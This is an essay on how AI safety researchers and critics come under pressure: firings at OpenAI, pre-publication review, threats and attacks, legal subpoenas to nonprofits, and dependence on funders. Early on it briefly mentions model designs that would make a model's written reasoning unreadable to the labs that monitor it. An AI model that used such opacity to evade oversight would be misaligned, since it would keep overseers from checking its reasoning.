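The three each give a different reason for their dismissal. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said he got no details and nothing in writing, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, 2026). Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which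 he denied (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, a matter that involved no one outside the company. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

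On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the committees and advisers who oversee safety at OpenAI. They denied being the source of a recent article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. (Labs check on their models partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and a different design could make that reasoning unreadable.) The three said the article had damaged their effort to get several companies to agree on limits to such designs. They wrote that Balesni had been pursuing that agreement with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Korbak, they said, had done his best to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing during the Hugging Face investigation.

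Their main complaint was about the effect on the remaining staff. If conduct that was normal in September was grounds for dismissal in October, they said, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to keep its models monitorable, and to state clearly how staff may work with external organisations.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". A research leader told staff in a memo that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that the company agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies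 they had violated, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

More details came out later in October. OpenAI suspected the researchers of passing model designs to an outside expert through the encrypted messaging app Signal, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The company was already worried about leaks because police had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

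Disappearing messages are poor evidence for either side. People who leak secrets use them, but so do many people who work in security and dislike leaving records. The setting also deleted any messages that might have settled the question. Contact with Redwood was not suspicious in itself, because OpenAI had let researchers from both METR and Redwood examine its internal records of the breach. But an employee could have permission to discuss the breach without having permission to discuss designs for new models.

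OpenAI and the three people it fired agree that Korbak was in close contact with METR, Balesni shared edited documents with outsiders, and Wang opened an email that was not meant for her. They disagree about whether OpenAI had authorised Korbak's and Balesni's actions, whether anything confidential was disclosed, and whether these were the real reasons for the firings. Balesni called the firings "pretextual" and said OpenAI had punished the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

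Their public statements alone do not explain why OpenAI dismissed these three. All three had posted on X in September about safety or slowing down, but 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July letter, and OpenAI can't have dismissed more than a small fraction of them. Close ties to outside safety organisations set Korbak and Balesni apart much more clearly. That fits both OpenAI's account, in which they were careless with information, and Wang's, in which the company wanted to discourage such ties. Three simultaneous dismissals for different offences could mean that one leak inquiry turned up several breaches, or that managers wanted a group gone and found a reason for each member. Nobody has published evidence that would show which explanation is right.

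METR could say whether anything in Korbak's messages was unusual, but it declined to comment. It may have been bound by confidentiality or thought the matter was none of its business. It also depends on OpenAI for model access, which gives it a reason to stay out of the company's disputes.

The case that OpenAI left its rules unclear is stronger than the case that it retaliated. The company says its policies were clear, but it has not said which policies it meant, and it told staff it agreed with recommendations that included clearer rules for outside work.

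### How colleagues reacted

The best evidence that the dismissals chilled other staff comes from the three people who lost their jobs. They were in touch with former colleagues and well placed to know, but they also had a grievance. Forlini described continuing argument about the firings inside OpenAI, so staff were not too frightened to discuss them with one another. That is little evidence of whether they still felt able to call METR. OpenAI could find out by counting its researchers' messages to outside evaluators before and after 1 October, but it has published no such figures.

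In a letter about the case dated 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested a reply by 13 November. The letter drew partly on press reports, so it does not independently confirm the researchers' story. The lawmakers' term "whistleblowers" also doesn't describe Korbak's account well. His defence is that he was doing the job OpenAI had given him, which is nearly the opposite of going outside the company to expose it.

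The lawmakers also wrote, citing *The New York Times*, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the company could release the models on time. By that account, the company ignored the warning. Being ignored discourages people from speaking up even without retaliation, because an employee who expects no result has little reason to take even a small risk.

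The researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR did not come true. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other organisations to assess its models from the inside, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomed this, but thought it fell short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

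Employees who talk to Apollo Research, one of the four, now have clearer permission than Korbak apparently had with METR, but the terms for Apollo limit what they can make public this way. Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, so it can't publish a concern that rests only on an employee's word without OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

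### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had dismissed another safety researcher on similar grounds two years earlier. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Woo and Palazzolo, April 2024) reported that the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner worked on a team devoted to keeping AI safe for society and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman the previous autumn. It was not clear what information the two researchers had allegedly leaked.

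Aschenbrenner gave his version that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent it to some members of the board. Managers were angry, and he received a formal warning. Later the company searched for leaks and found that he had shared a document about preparing for advanced AI with three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues shared such drafts all the time. When he asked what in the document was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

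He says OpenAI told him outright that the security memo was the reason it was firing him instead of warning him again. If so, this is the mixed case, in which an employer finds a real or arguable breach but chooses the punishment because of something the employee said. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security.

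In both episodes, safety researchers shared edited material with outside experts, thought this was normal, and lost their jobs over it. The resemblance makes it more likely that OpenAI's written rules on sharing were stricter than its everyday practice. When everyone breaks a rule, managers can choose whom to punish, and employees who have annoyed them have the most reason to worry. OpenAI may also have tolerated harmless sharing and fired only people who had gone too far. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the documents. After April 2024, OpenAI's safety staff had a well-publicised warning that getting informal feedback from outside could get them fired, yet at least two of them still kept close outside contacts in 2026. Either the first dismissal did not frighten them much or they believed they had permission.

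### Review before publication

An employer can also restrict what researchers say without threatening their jobs. AI labs review papers before publication, and the review can delay, weaken or block a paper. Some review is sensible, because a paper can give away a commercial secret or explain how to misuse a model. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and a majority wanted institutions to check papers for potential harms before releasing them. Critics object to reviewers who protect the company's reputation.

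Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI governance researcher who refused to sign its exit papers, described to Fortune (2024) a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say in what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. Kokotajlo was discussing a wave of resignations. Fortune reported in October 2024 that around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left within a few months.

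Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for AGI, resigned in the same month. In a public farewell he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could not easily write about everything he thought important. He accepted that companies could reasonably limit what staff publish, and had helped to write several versions of OpenAI's own policy, but for him "the constraints have become too much". OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry. His account is unusually credible because he left on friendly terms and concedes most of the company's case. Even so, he waited until the day he left to publish his sharpest judgement, that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI.

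In December 2025 *WIRED* reported similar complaints about OpenAI's economic research. People familiar with the work said the company had become more reluctant to publish negative findings about AI's economic effects, such as job losses. At least two members of the team had left. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff afterwards that the company should not avoid hard subjects. He argued that because it was putting AI into the world, it had to build solutions as well as describe problems. A spokesman said the team did rigorous work and studied disruption as well as benefits. Job losses are not a catastrophic risk, but a company that hesitates to publish bad findings about employment has at least as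 much reason to hesitate over findings about extinction risk.

Google DeepMind's restrictions on publishing seem to be motivated more by competition. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* spoke to seven current and former researchers there, who described tougher vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Most such papers would help rivals build better models, and withholding them does little to distort the debate about risk. More troublingly, the researchers also said the company was reluctant to release results that made its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than a competitor's, and that it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT for fear of seeming hostile. DeepMind replied that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company said that DeepMind routinely released work on security flaws after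 giving the affected firms time to fix them.

In Google's best-known dispute over a paper, Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team, lost her job in late 2020. Managers had told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models, including bias, environmental impact and misleading text, or remove the Google authors' names from it. Gebru set conditions for agreeing and said she would otherwise arrange to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but she says it fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant work and fell below the company's standard for publication. Gebru has since become a prominent critic of talk about extinction from AI.

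That December, Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. More than two thousand Google employees signed a protest over Gebru's departure. It is harder to know how many researchers quietly chose safer subjects the following year.

Selective review can mislead readers even if every published sentence is true. Suppose a lab's researchers complete 20 studies, ten that make its products look good and ten that make them look bad. If reviewers approve all the favourable studies and half of the unfavourable ones, two-thirds of the lab's 15 published papers will be favourable. Researchers who notice the pattern will start fewer studies that might make the products look bad, so reviewers will have fewer to block.

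### Jobs lost over public posts

Labs also react to speech unrelated to safety. Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, resigned in February 2025 after posting his personal ranking of AI models for coding. He had placed Grok 3 below several OpenAI models and marked its position as a guess. xAI had not yet released Grok 3, but Musk had already talked about it in public. De Kraker said xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, on the grounds that acknowledging Grok 3's existence revealed confidential information.

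Michael Druggan left xAI that July after writing on X that he could accept the replacement of humanity by a worthy AI successor. Asked about the departure, Musk cited "philosophical disagreements". In January 2026 another engineer, Sulaiman Ghori, left days after describing xAI's inner workings in a long podcast interview. He publicly wished his former colleagues well and gave no reason for leaving, so any connection with the interview is a guess.

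Musk talks openly about the risk of extinction, so an xAI employee who did the same would hardly embarrass him. De Kraker got into trouble over a coding ranking, and Druggan lost his job after expressing too little concern about human extinction. An employer may therefore tolerate talk of catastrophe but restrict what its staff say on other subjects, and at some companies employees who are less alarmed may be the ones whose opinions are unwelcome.

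### What people say they would do

Most people at the labs have never had to choose between speaking out and keeping a job. A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, presented at the AI conference IJCAI in 2022, asked researchers how they would respond if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without human control. Researchers overwhelmingly opposed such work, yet only 25% said they would speak out publicly. Quieter responses, such as avoiding the project, are less risky and may seem more useful.

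Even 25% is probably too high as a forecast, because people overestimate their own courage. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange tested this in 2012. An experimenter asked students in Amsterdam to write to their friends in praise of a study that sounded harmful, and left them alone with a form for reporting it to an ethics committee. When the researchers described the situation to other students, 64.5% predicted that they would report the study. Of the 149 students who actually faced the choice, 9.4% did. If AI researchers overestimate themselves by the same factor of about seven, the 25% falls to less than 4%. A study of Dutch students is weak evidence of how well-paid engineers would behave, but the engineers have far more to lose, which could make them even less likely to report.

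The figure was similar in the closest real case. In 2024 *TIME* reported that nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, around 5% of its staff, had signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations. The contracts were for cloud computing and AI services, which many people find less objectionable than autonomous weapons. However, the employees wrote to their own management, which takes less nerve than speaking to the press. The survey also covered many academics, who would not be risking the same kind of job.

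Willingness to speak about AI risk itself appears to have grown. Four current OpenAI employees signed the Right to Warn letter of June 2024, all anonymously. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. They were its best-known supporters, and none of them worked for a frontier lab. Two years later, 394 OpenAI employees signed the letter on pacing. That was still well under a quarter of the company, which already had several thousand employees in 2025, though many of those who did not sign presumably disagreed with the letter or had no opinion. Signing was also safer than acting alone, since OpenAI could not easily dismiss 394 people. Korbak, Wang and Balesni lost their jobs over their own individual conduct, so their dismissals give colleagues more reason to fear an unrecorded conversation with an outside expert than signing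 the next petition.

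## Harassment, legal demands and funding pressure on outside commentators

AI labs cannot fire academics, activists, bloggers or the heads of small charities, but these people can still lose money, privacy or physical safety for speaking about AI. Strangers are often responsible, and they also target lab employees who become publicly known.

Almost anyone who meets a hostile response can call it an attempt to silence them, so it helps to specify what the response was. Criticism means arguing that a claim is false or that someone has behaved badly. In a pile-on, many people turn on one person at about the same time, and the volume does harm even if most of the messages are mild. Someone who makes a targeted threat tells a particular person that she or her family will be hurt. A legal demand uses the courts, or the prospect of a lawsuit, to make someone hand over documents, pay money or stop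 talking.

Pressure can fairly be called "silencing" if it works as well against true statements as against false ones. A death threat always qualifies, because it frightens an accurate forecaster as much as a bad one. Criticism isn't silencing, because its effect depends on reasons the audience can check. A legal demand is silencing when it goes well beyond what the case requires and the cost of answering it punishes the recipient. Pile-ons are harder to classify.

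Suppose an economist writes that half of AI researchers expect human extinction. A statistician replies that she has misread the survey, in which half of the researchers put the chance at 5% or more, and calls the mistake embarrassing. Eight thousand people repost the reply, and the economist stops writing about AI. If she still has views she would like to publish, she is censoring herself. But nobody has silenced her, because the reply was correct and the reposts only spread the correction as far as the error had spread. It would be harassment if some of those people wrote to her dean or kept insulting her when she wrote about other subjects. One way to tell criticism from harassment is to ask whether the pressure would stop if she corrected the mistake.

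Large audiences also produce threats that nobody organises. Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views. If one view in a million had led to a threat, he would have received more than 110, even if every prominent critic of the post had been polite.

### Threats and attacks

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because it feared that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, might harm its staff. The company circulated pictures of him and told employees to hide where they worked by taking off their badges when they left the building and not wearing clothes with its logo. A senior member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of "active threat activity". Kirchner had announced before dawn that day that he was no longer part of Stop AI. In a statement reproduced by Techdirt, the group accused him of assaulting another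 member who had refused to give him access to its funds. His intentions remain unclear, so the lockdown is not evidence that he planned an attack.

According to Nolan (2026), a man threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's house in April 2026, and an hour later police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to smash his way in with a chair. Two days later, police arrested two more people after someone fired a gun near the house, though it was unclear whether Altman was the target. Prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted murder and attempted arson. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) reported in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that officers found a manifesto calling for the killing of AI executives and investors. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty. At a court appearance in July, the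 judge scheduled a preliminary hearing and more information emerged about his mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

Anthropic's staff received threats too. Ellis and colleagues describe a man who allegedly threatened to skin the children of company employees after applying for a job there under a false name. Five days after the attack on Altman's house, another man slipped into the company's lobby and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed". He said he needed to warn someone, so he may not have meant it as a threat. Not all of the violence was related to fears of catastrophe. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that days before the attack on Altman's house, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis council member who had backed an unpopular data centre in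 his district.

By July, executives at large and small companies were reconsidering their personal security and how they talked about their products. An executive might stop predicting mass unemployment because she fears for her children, which is a chilling effect, or because the prediction annoys customers, which is marketing. Most executives probably have both motives, and a company has no reason to say which mattered more.

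### Blame for the violence

Within days, people who warn about AI catastrophe were accused of having caused the attack. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI member" in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* and described the attack as the predictable result of an ideology with billions of dollars behind it. PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), the group condemned the attack and said that the suspect had joined its server on the chat service Discord about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages there. Posting about 17 messages a year on a public server is a much looser connection than "member" suggests.

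Altman wrote that he sympathised with some of the hostility to technology but that "we should de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He also mentioned an "incendiary article" from a few days before. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, he later regretted the phrase and said he had had a tough day. Altman was right to take the remark back, because a journalist who publishes a critical article has not threatened anyone.

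The more serious accusation is that believing in extreme AI risk logically justifies violence. Jordan Shatal, in an essay summarised by The AI Daily Brief, asks what moral principle would limit someone to writing op-eds if she truly believed that AI threatened everyone's life. PauseAI answers that violence against anyone contradicts its purpose. Violence is also impractical, because burning one executive's gate does not stop several companies and countries from building AI, and it discredits the people trying to pass laws. A person can therefore believe the risk is very high and still have good reasons to reject violence, though some frightened readers may not see them.

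An article on Tech Policy Press argues that less apocalyptic language would help prevent attacks, and compares the present danger with the bombings of Ted Kaczynski, who thought that industrial society was heading for disaster. The AI companies' own language may also contribute. Experts told Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism*, that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. Both effects are possible, but one suspect whose criminal case is unresolved is too little evidence to judge the size of either. The attack also doesn't affect whether the warnings about AI are correct.

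Critics of the labs showed little sign of softening their language after they were blamed. The letter on pacing appeared in July, and Coxon and Evan Hubinger published their warnings in September. By December some activists were debating more drastic tactics, though *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) found a gap between how urgent they thought the danger was and how willing they were to act drastically. All of this evidence comes from people who kept talking, so it would not include someone who stopped, such as a volunteer who deleted her account on 11 April.

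Companies' security measures could also discourage peaceful critics. Krištopaitytė (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists. A company whose staff have received death threats has good reason to watch for more. But activists who heard about the system might avoid lawful activity, as some Wikipedia readers in Penney's study seem to have done. This would be especially likely if they could not tell whether the system looked for threats or for anyone who attended a protest.

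### Pile-ons, and whether they drive people away

Coxon's resignation set off a pile-on against people who warn about AI, which Tyler Johnston, founder of a small watchdog called the Midas Project, described in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). Accounts on X published long threads claiming to expose former lab employees and safety organisations, and accused them of running a paid campaign for left-wing causes or for OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying the attacks. He has an interest in the matter because he has faced such accusations himself, but he concedes that many groups that warn about AI are well funded and deserve scrutiny. If he is right about the amplification, that changes who is responsible for the pile-on, but particular accusations could still be true.

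Critics of the focus on extinction have also been targeted. After Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google, *The Verge* reported in March 2021 that she and her supporters were facing a campaign of online harassment. The abuse was about her dispute with Google, not her views on extinction, which became prominent later. She continued her work and founded her own research institute that December. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the accelerationist movement, which wants AI developed as fast as possible, also kept posting after *Forbes* published the name behind his pseudonym in 2023.

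Well-known commentators who keep speaking publicly under pressure are unrepresentative, because they have followers who defend them and some benefit from the conflict. The people most likely to withdraw are those whose absence few readers would notice, so researchers have had to use surveys and activity records to find them.

In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19. About 15% had received death threats, and 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence. Those attacked most often were also the most likely to say that the experience had greatly affected their willingness to give interviews. Yet most respondents described their dealings with the media as mainly positive. The survey did not use a random sample. It could overstate harassment because scientists with a bad experience had more reason to answer, or understate it because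 those who had already withdrawn from public life were harder to reach.

A 2017 poll for Amnesty International came closer to measuring withdrawal. Of the 4,000 women polled in eight countries, 23% had experienced online abuse or harassment, and 32% of those women said they had stopped posting their opinions on certain issues. The women were members of the general public reporting their own behaviour, which people do not always remember accurately.

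Ivan Smirnov, Camelia Oprea and Markus Strohmaier avoided that problem in 2023 by studying what people did. They used software to score 57 million comments for toxicity on the personal discussion pages of 8.5 million Wikipedia editors. After receiving a toxic comment, editors lost between half a day and two days of activity in the short term, and were more likely to leave the site altogether. The drop from one comment is small, but a pile-on can bring hundreds. The study could not fully separate the effect of the abuse from the effect of the quarrel that provoked it, since an editor who loses an argument may leave even if everyone was polite.

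Together, the three studies make it likely that abuse drives some people out of the debate about AI risk, though most of those affected probably cut back rather than leave. The size of the effect is much less certain. An AI researcher can usually stop posting without harming her career, so withdrawing is easier for her than for a public health official whose job includes giving interviews. A volunteer editor can leave just as easily, but has no salary, security team or circle of like-minded colleagues. The studies cannot show whether abuse drives out more people who are alarmed about AI or more who are not.

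### OpenAI's subpoenas

A subpoena is a legal order to give evidence or hand over documents, and a party to a lawsuit can send one to outsiders who may know something relevant. Subpoenas can also help activists. In November 2025 a man climbed on stage during a public talk to serve one on Altman, and the activist group Stop AI said he was its public defender. Altman could not reasonably say that this subpoena silenced him. OpenAI's subpoenas that year are harder to defend because of what the company asked for.

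Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, was suing to stop the company from becoming a more conventional for-profit business. OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing him of harassing it. From August 2025 it sent subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven received one: the Midas Project, Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the San Francisco Foundation.

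OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, which had three full-time employees and had worked on California's SB 53, and separately subpoenaed its lawyer, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy brought the papers to Calvin's home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, a commentary hostile to the company, reproduces the nine requests for documents. Most concerned Musk. OpenAI wanted to know whether he had helped found Encode, funded it or coordinated with it, and whether Encode knew about the February 2025 bid to buy OpenAI. Two requests also named Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

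Three of the requests went much further. One was for the identity of every Encode funder, with amounts and dates. Another covered all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure. The seventh request was for everything concerning SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI", while the legislature was still debating the bill. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly received similar requests about two other California bills.

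Johnston was the only employee of The Midas Project, which had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. The group had helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report that drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI staff. If Johnston had complied in full, OpenAI would have learned which of its former employees had talked to him. The subpoenas could therefore discourage people who never received one, such as OpenAI researchers, from talking to a watchdog, because the company's lawyers might one day read the watchdog's notes.

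Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas on X. Encode had filed an amicus brief, an outsider's argument to the court, in support of Musk's side. Kwon thought it odd for a safety group to side with Musk and wanted to know whether a competitor was funding its work. He called the subpoenas routine and said that requests for "all" documents are standard opening language, which lawyers on each side then narrow. He also said the process server had called Calvin in advance to arrange the visit. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told The Decoder that the company wanted "transparency" about who funded the groups and whether their backers owned stakes in competitors.

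OpenAI's suspicion had some basis. On a web page presenting its side of the dispute, OpenAI cites evidence that Musk coordinated with Zuckerberg against it, and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. In other cases the suspicion was far-fetched. The Decoder reports that OpenAI suspected the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. Kwon also wrote that the Midas Project had been "suddenly" formed. Johnston replied that it was 19 months old and had once described OpenAI as saintly compared with Musk's xAI.

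Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later campaigned with some of the groups, conceded that OpenAI was entitled to evidence about Musk's alleged harassment if its requests were narrow. But he pointed out that nonprofits routinely file amicus briefs and seldom receive subpoenas for it, and that three of the other groups had not filed one in the case. The groups shared an opposition to the restructuring. In August a judge said the court was reconsidering its permission for OpenAI to pursue part of this evidence, "having seen the scope" of what the company was seeking.

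The journalist Timothy Lee suggested a less sinister explanation: OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That plausibly explains the original wording, but not why Kwon kept defending the requests after their breadth became public. Whatever the motive, the request about SB 53 was much broader than a search for Musk's money required, and even a group with nothing to hide would have had to pay a lawyer to resist it. If silencing means pressure that works regardless of who is right, the request was silencing, even if nobody at OpenAI intended it.

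Encode told OpenAI that it would not hand over any documents and never heard back. Lawyers who worked for free saved Encode thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life, but it did not stop him from speaking. He delayed for strategic reasons, keeping the details to himself until Governor Newsom had signed SB 53. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, that he did not want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill.

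Johnston had more lasting trouble with insurers. He told Field that he looked for legal insurance after the subpoena and every insurer turned him down, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists the case as one nonprofit that "lost insurance coverage", but by his account he failed to get new cover rather than losing an existing policy. Either way, an uninsured watchdog has to think harder about publishing anything that could lead to a lawsuit. Insurers have no stake in the argument about AI, and OpenAI may not have foreseen how they would react. Johnston still criticises the company in public. In a later interview that Landymore describes in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*, he called it "a bit scary" that so valuable a company had his address.

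### Joshua Achiam's objection

Calvin told his story on X on 10 October 2025. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, answered the same day in a thread he described as his own views. He began by saying he was speaking at "possibly a risk to my whole career", then said "this doesn't seem great". He took no position on SB 53 but praised Calvin for speaking up.

Achiam compared the subpoenas with the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements, which he called the company's most significant crisis so far. He thought Daniel Kokotajlo had been "genuinely heroic" in that scandal, though he disagreed with him about a great deal. He concluded that OpenAI would lose the public's trust if it even seemed to "put the little guy in our crosshairs". He accepted that Musk was out to get the company, but said it could fight him with what was already public. He wrote that OpenAI must not become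 "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He posted the thread as an objection because he believed that abuses of power come from many small borderline choices to which nobody objects.

Achiam's fear for his career does not prove that OpenAI punishes dissent, since an employee of almost any company would worry about publicly criticising its lawyers. Kwon had just written that staff were free to express their own views on regulation. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded the seven-person mission alignment team, and AIWI records that Achiam, who led it, became the company's "chief futurist". Calling that retaliation would require some reason to think the team would have survived if he had kept quiet. OpenAI had already dissolved another safety team in the previous two years, so the change may have had nothing to do with him. He still had a job there four months after making a strong criticism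 under his own name, which is mildly reassuring for colleagues who might want to do the same.

### Dependence on funders

O'Leary's question about who pays for AI safety work is reasonable to ask in public, even if a subpoena was the wrong way to ask it. A funder can influence what a group says without giving any instructions, because the group knows the funder will read its next grant application.

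Relying on few donors makes this worse. Suppose a nonprofit has a budget of $2 million and publishes a controversial report that has a 5% chance of driving away any given donor. The expected loss is $100,000 whether the money comes from one donor or from ten who give $200,000 each. But with one donor, the nonprofit has a 5% chance of losing its whole budget, while with ten it has only about a one in 16,000 chance of losing half or more. This assumes that the ten donors decide independently. In a field as small as AI safety, donors know and advise one another, so having ten donors offers less protection than this calculation suggests.

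Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has for years been the largest donor in the field. In 2024 it withdrew from several causes, which Moskovitz attributed partly to non-financial burdens such as the attention and stress involved in defending controversial projects. Later that year Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, told readers that it could no longer count on the foundation's support and asked them for donations. Lightcone survived, and its head, Oliver Habryka, remained an outspoken critic of both labs and donors. Moskovitz did not present the cuts as a penalty for anyone's opinions, but any other grantee could see that embarrassing the donor might put its funding at risk.

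Funding pressure can suppress alarm as well as doubt. A grantee has reason to keep quiet about her doubts about the risk if her donor thinks catastrophe is likely. If the donor worries about his reputation, she has reason to avoid lurid warnings and street protests, and if he owns shares in a lab, she has reason to soften her criticism of that lab.

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) argues that the whole AI safety system pushes towards alarm. The foundation, which campaigns against what it regards as censorship, describes a loop in which safety organisations publicise alarming incidents, charities pay for journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear creates demand for more evaluators. It also objects that people who have invested in labs fund the institutions that assess them. Such overlaps exist. Jaan Tallinn, for example, led Anthropic's first large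 funding round and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. But a financial link shows only an opportunity for influence. In 2025 the institute scored Anthropic's whistleblowing policies below Google's and OpenAI's, which would be surprising if Tallinn's investment were shaping its verdicts.

The AI industry has far more money than the charities, and it spends some of it on politics. Mowshowitz points to a political fund of more than $100 million, associated with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which he says opposes any regulation of AI. The fund says it wants a single national framework instead of separate state laws. This spending mainly puts pressure on politicians. Researchers' more direct worry is the support they receive from the labs. METR says it has not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but the companies have given it free access to their models and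 credits to run them. An evaluator that refuses a lab's money can still lose this access, and would then have much less to report.

Neither side has identified a grantee who says they changed a particular conclusion to please a funder. This is weak evidence that none have, because they would have to admit it while seeking their next grant. Statements from people who have left the field would be more informative, as would comparing what the same researchers wrote before and after their funding changed.

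## Stating a milder view on purpose

Even a researcher who could not be fired, sued or defunded might understate her views on AI because she expects a milder statement to work better. People who advise governments have good reason to do this, since one meeting may be their only chance to make a case.

A researcher who holds back out of fear is protecting herself, while one who holds back strategically is protecting a bill or a project. Strategic restraint also differs from tact, which changes only the tone, so a researcher can tactfully tell a senator that she expects AI to kill everyone. It differs from lying, which means asserting something the speaker believes to be false. People argue most about the boundary between restraint and lying, because a true statement can still leave a listener with a false belief.

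### The adviser who talks only about weapons

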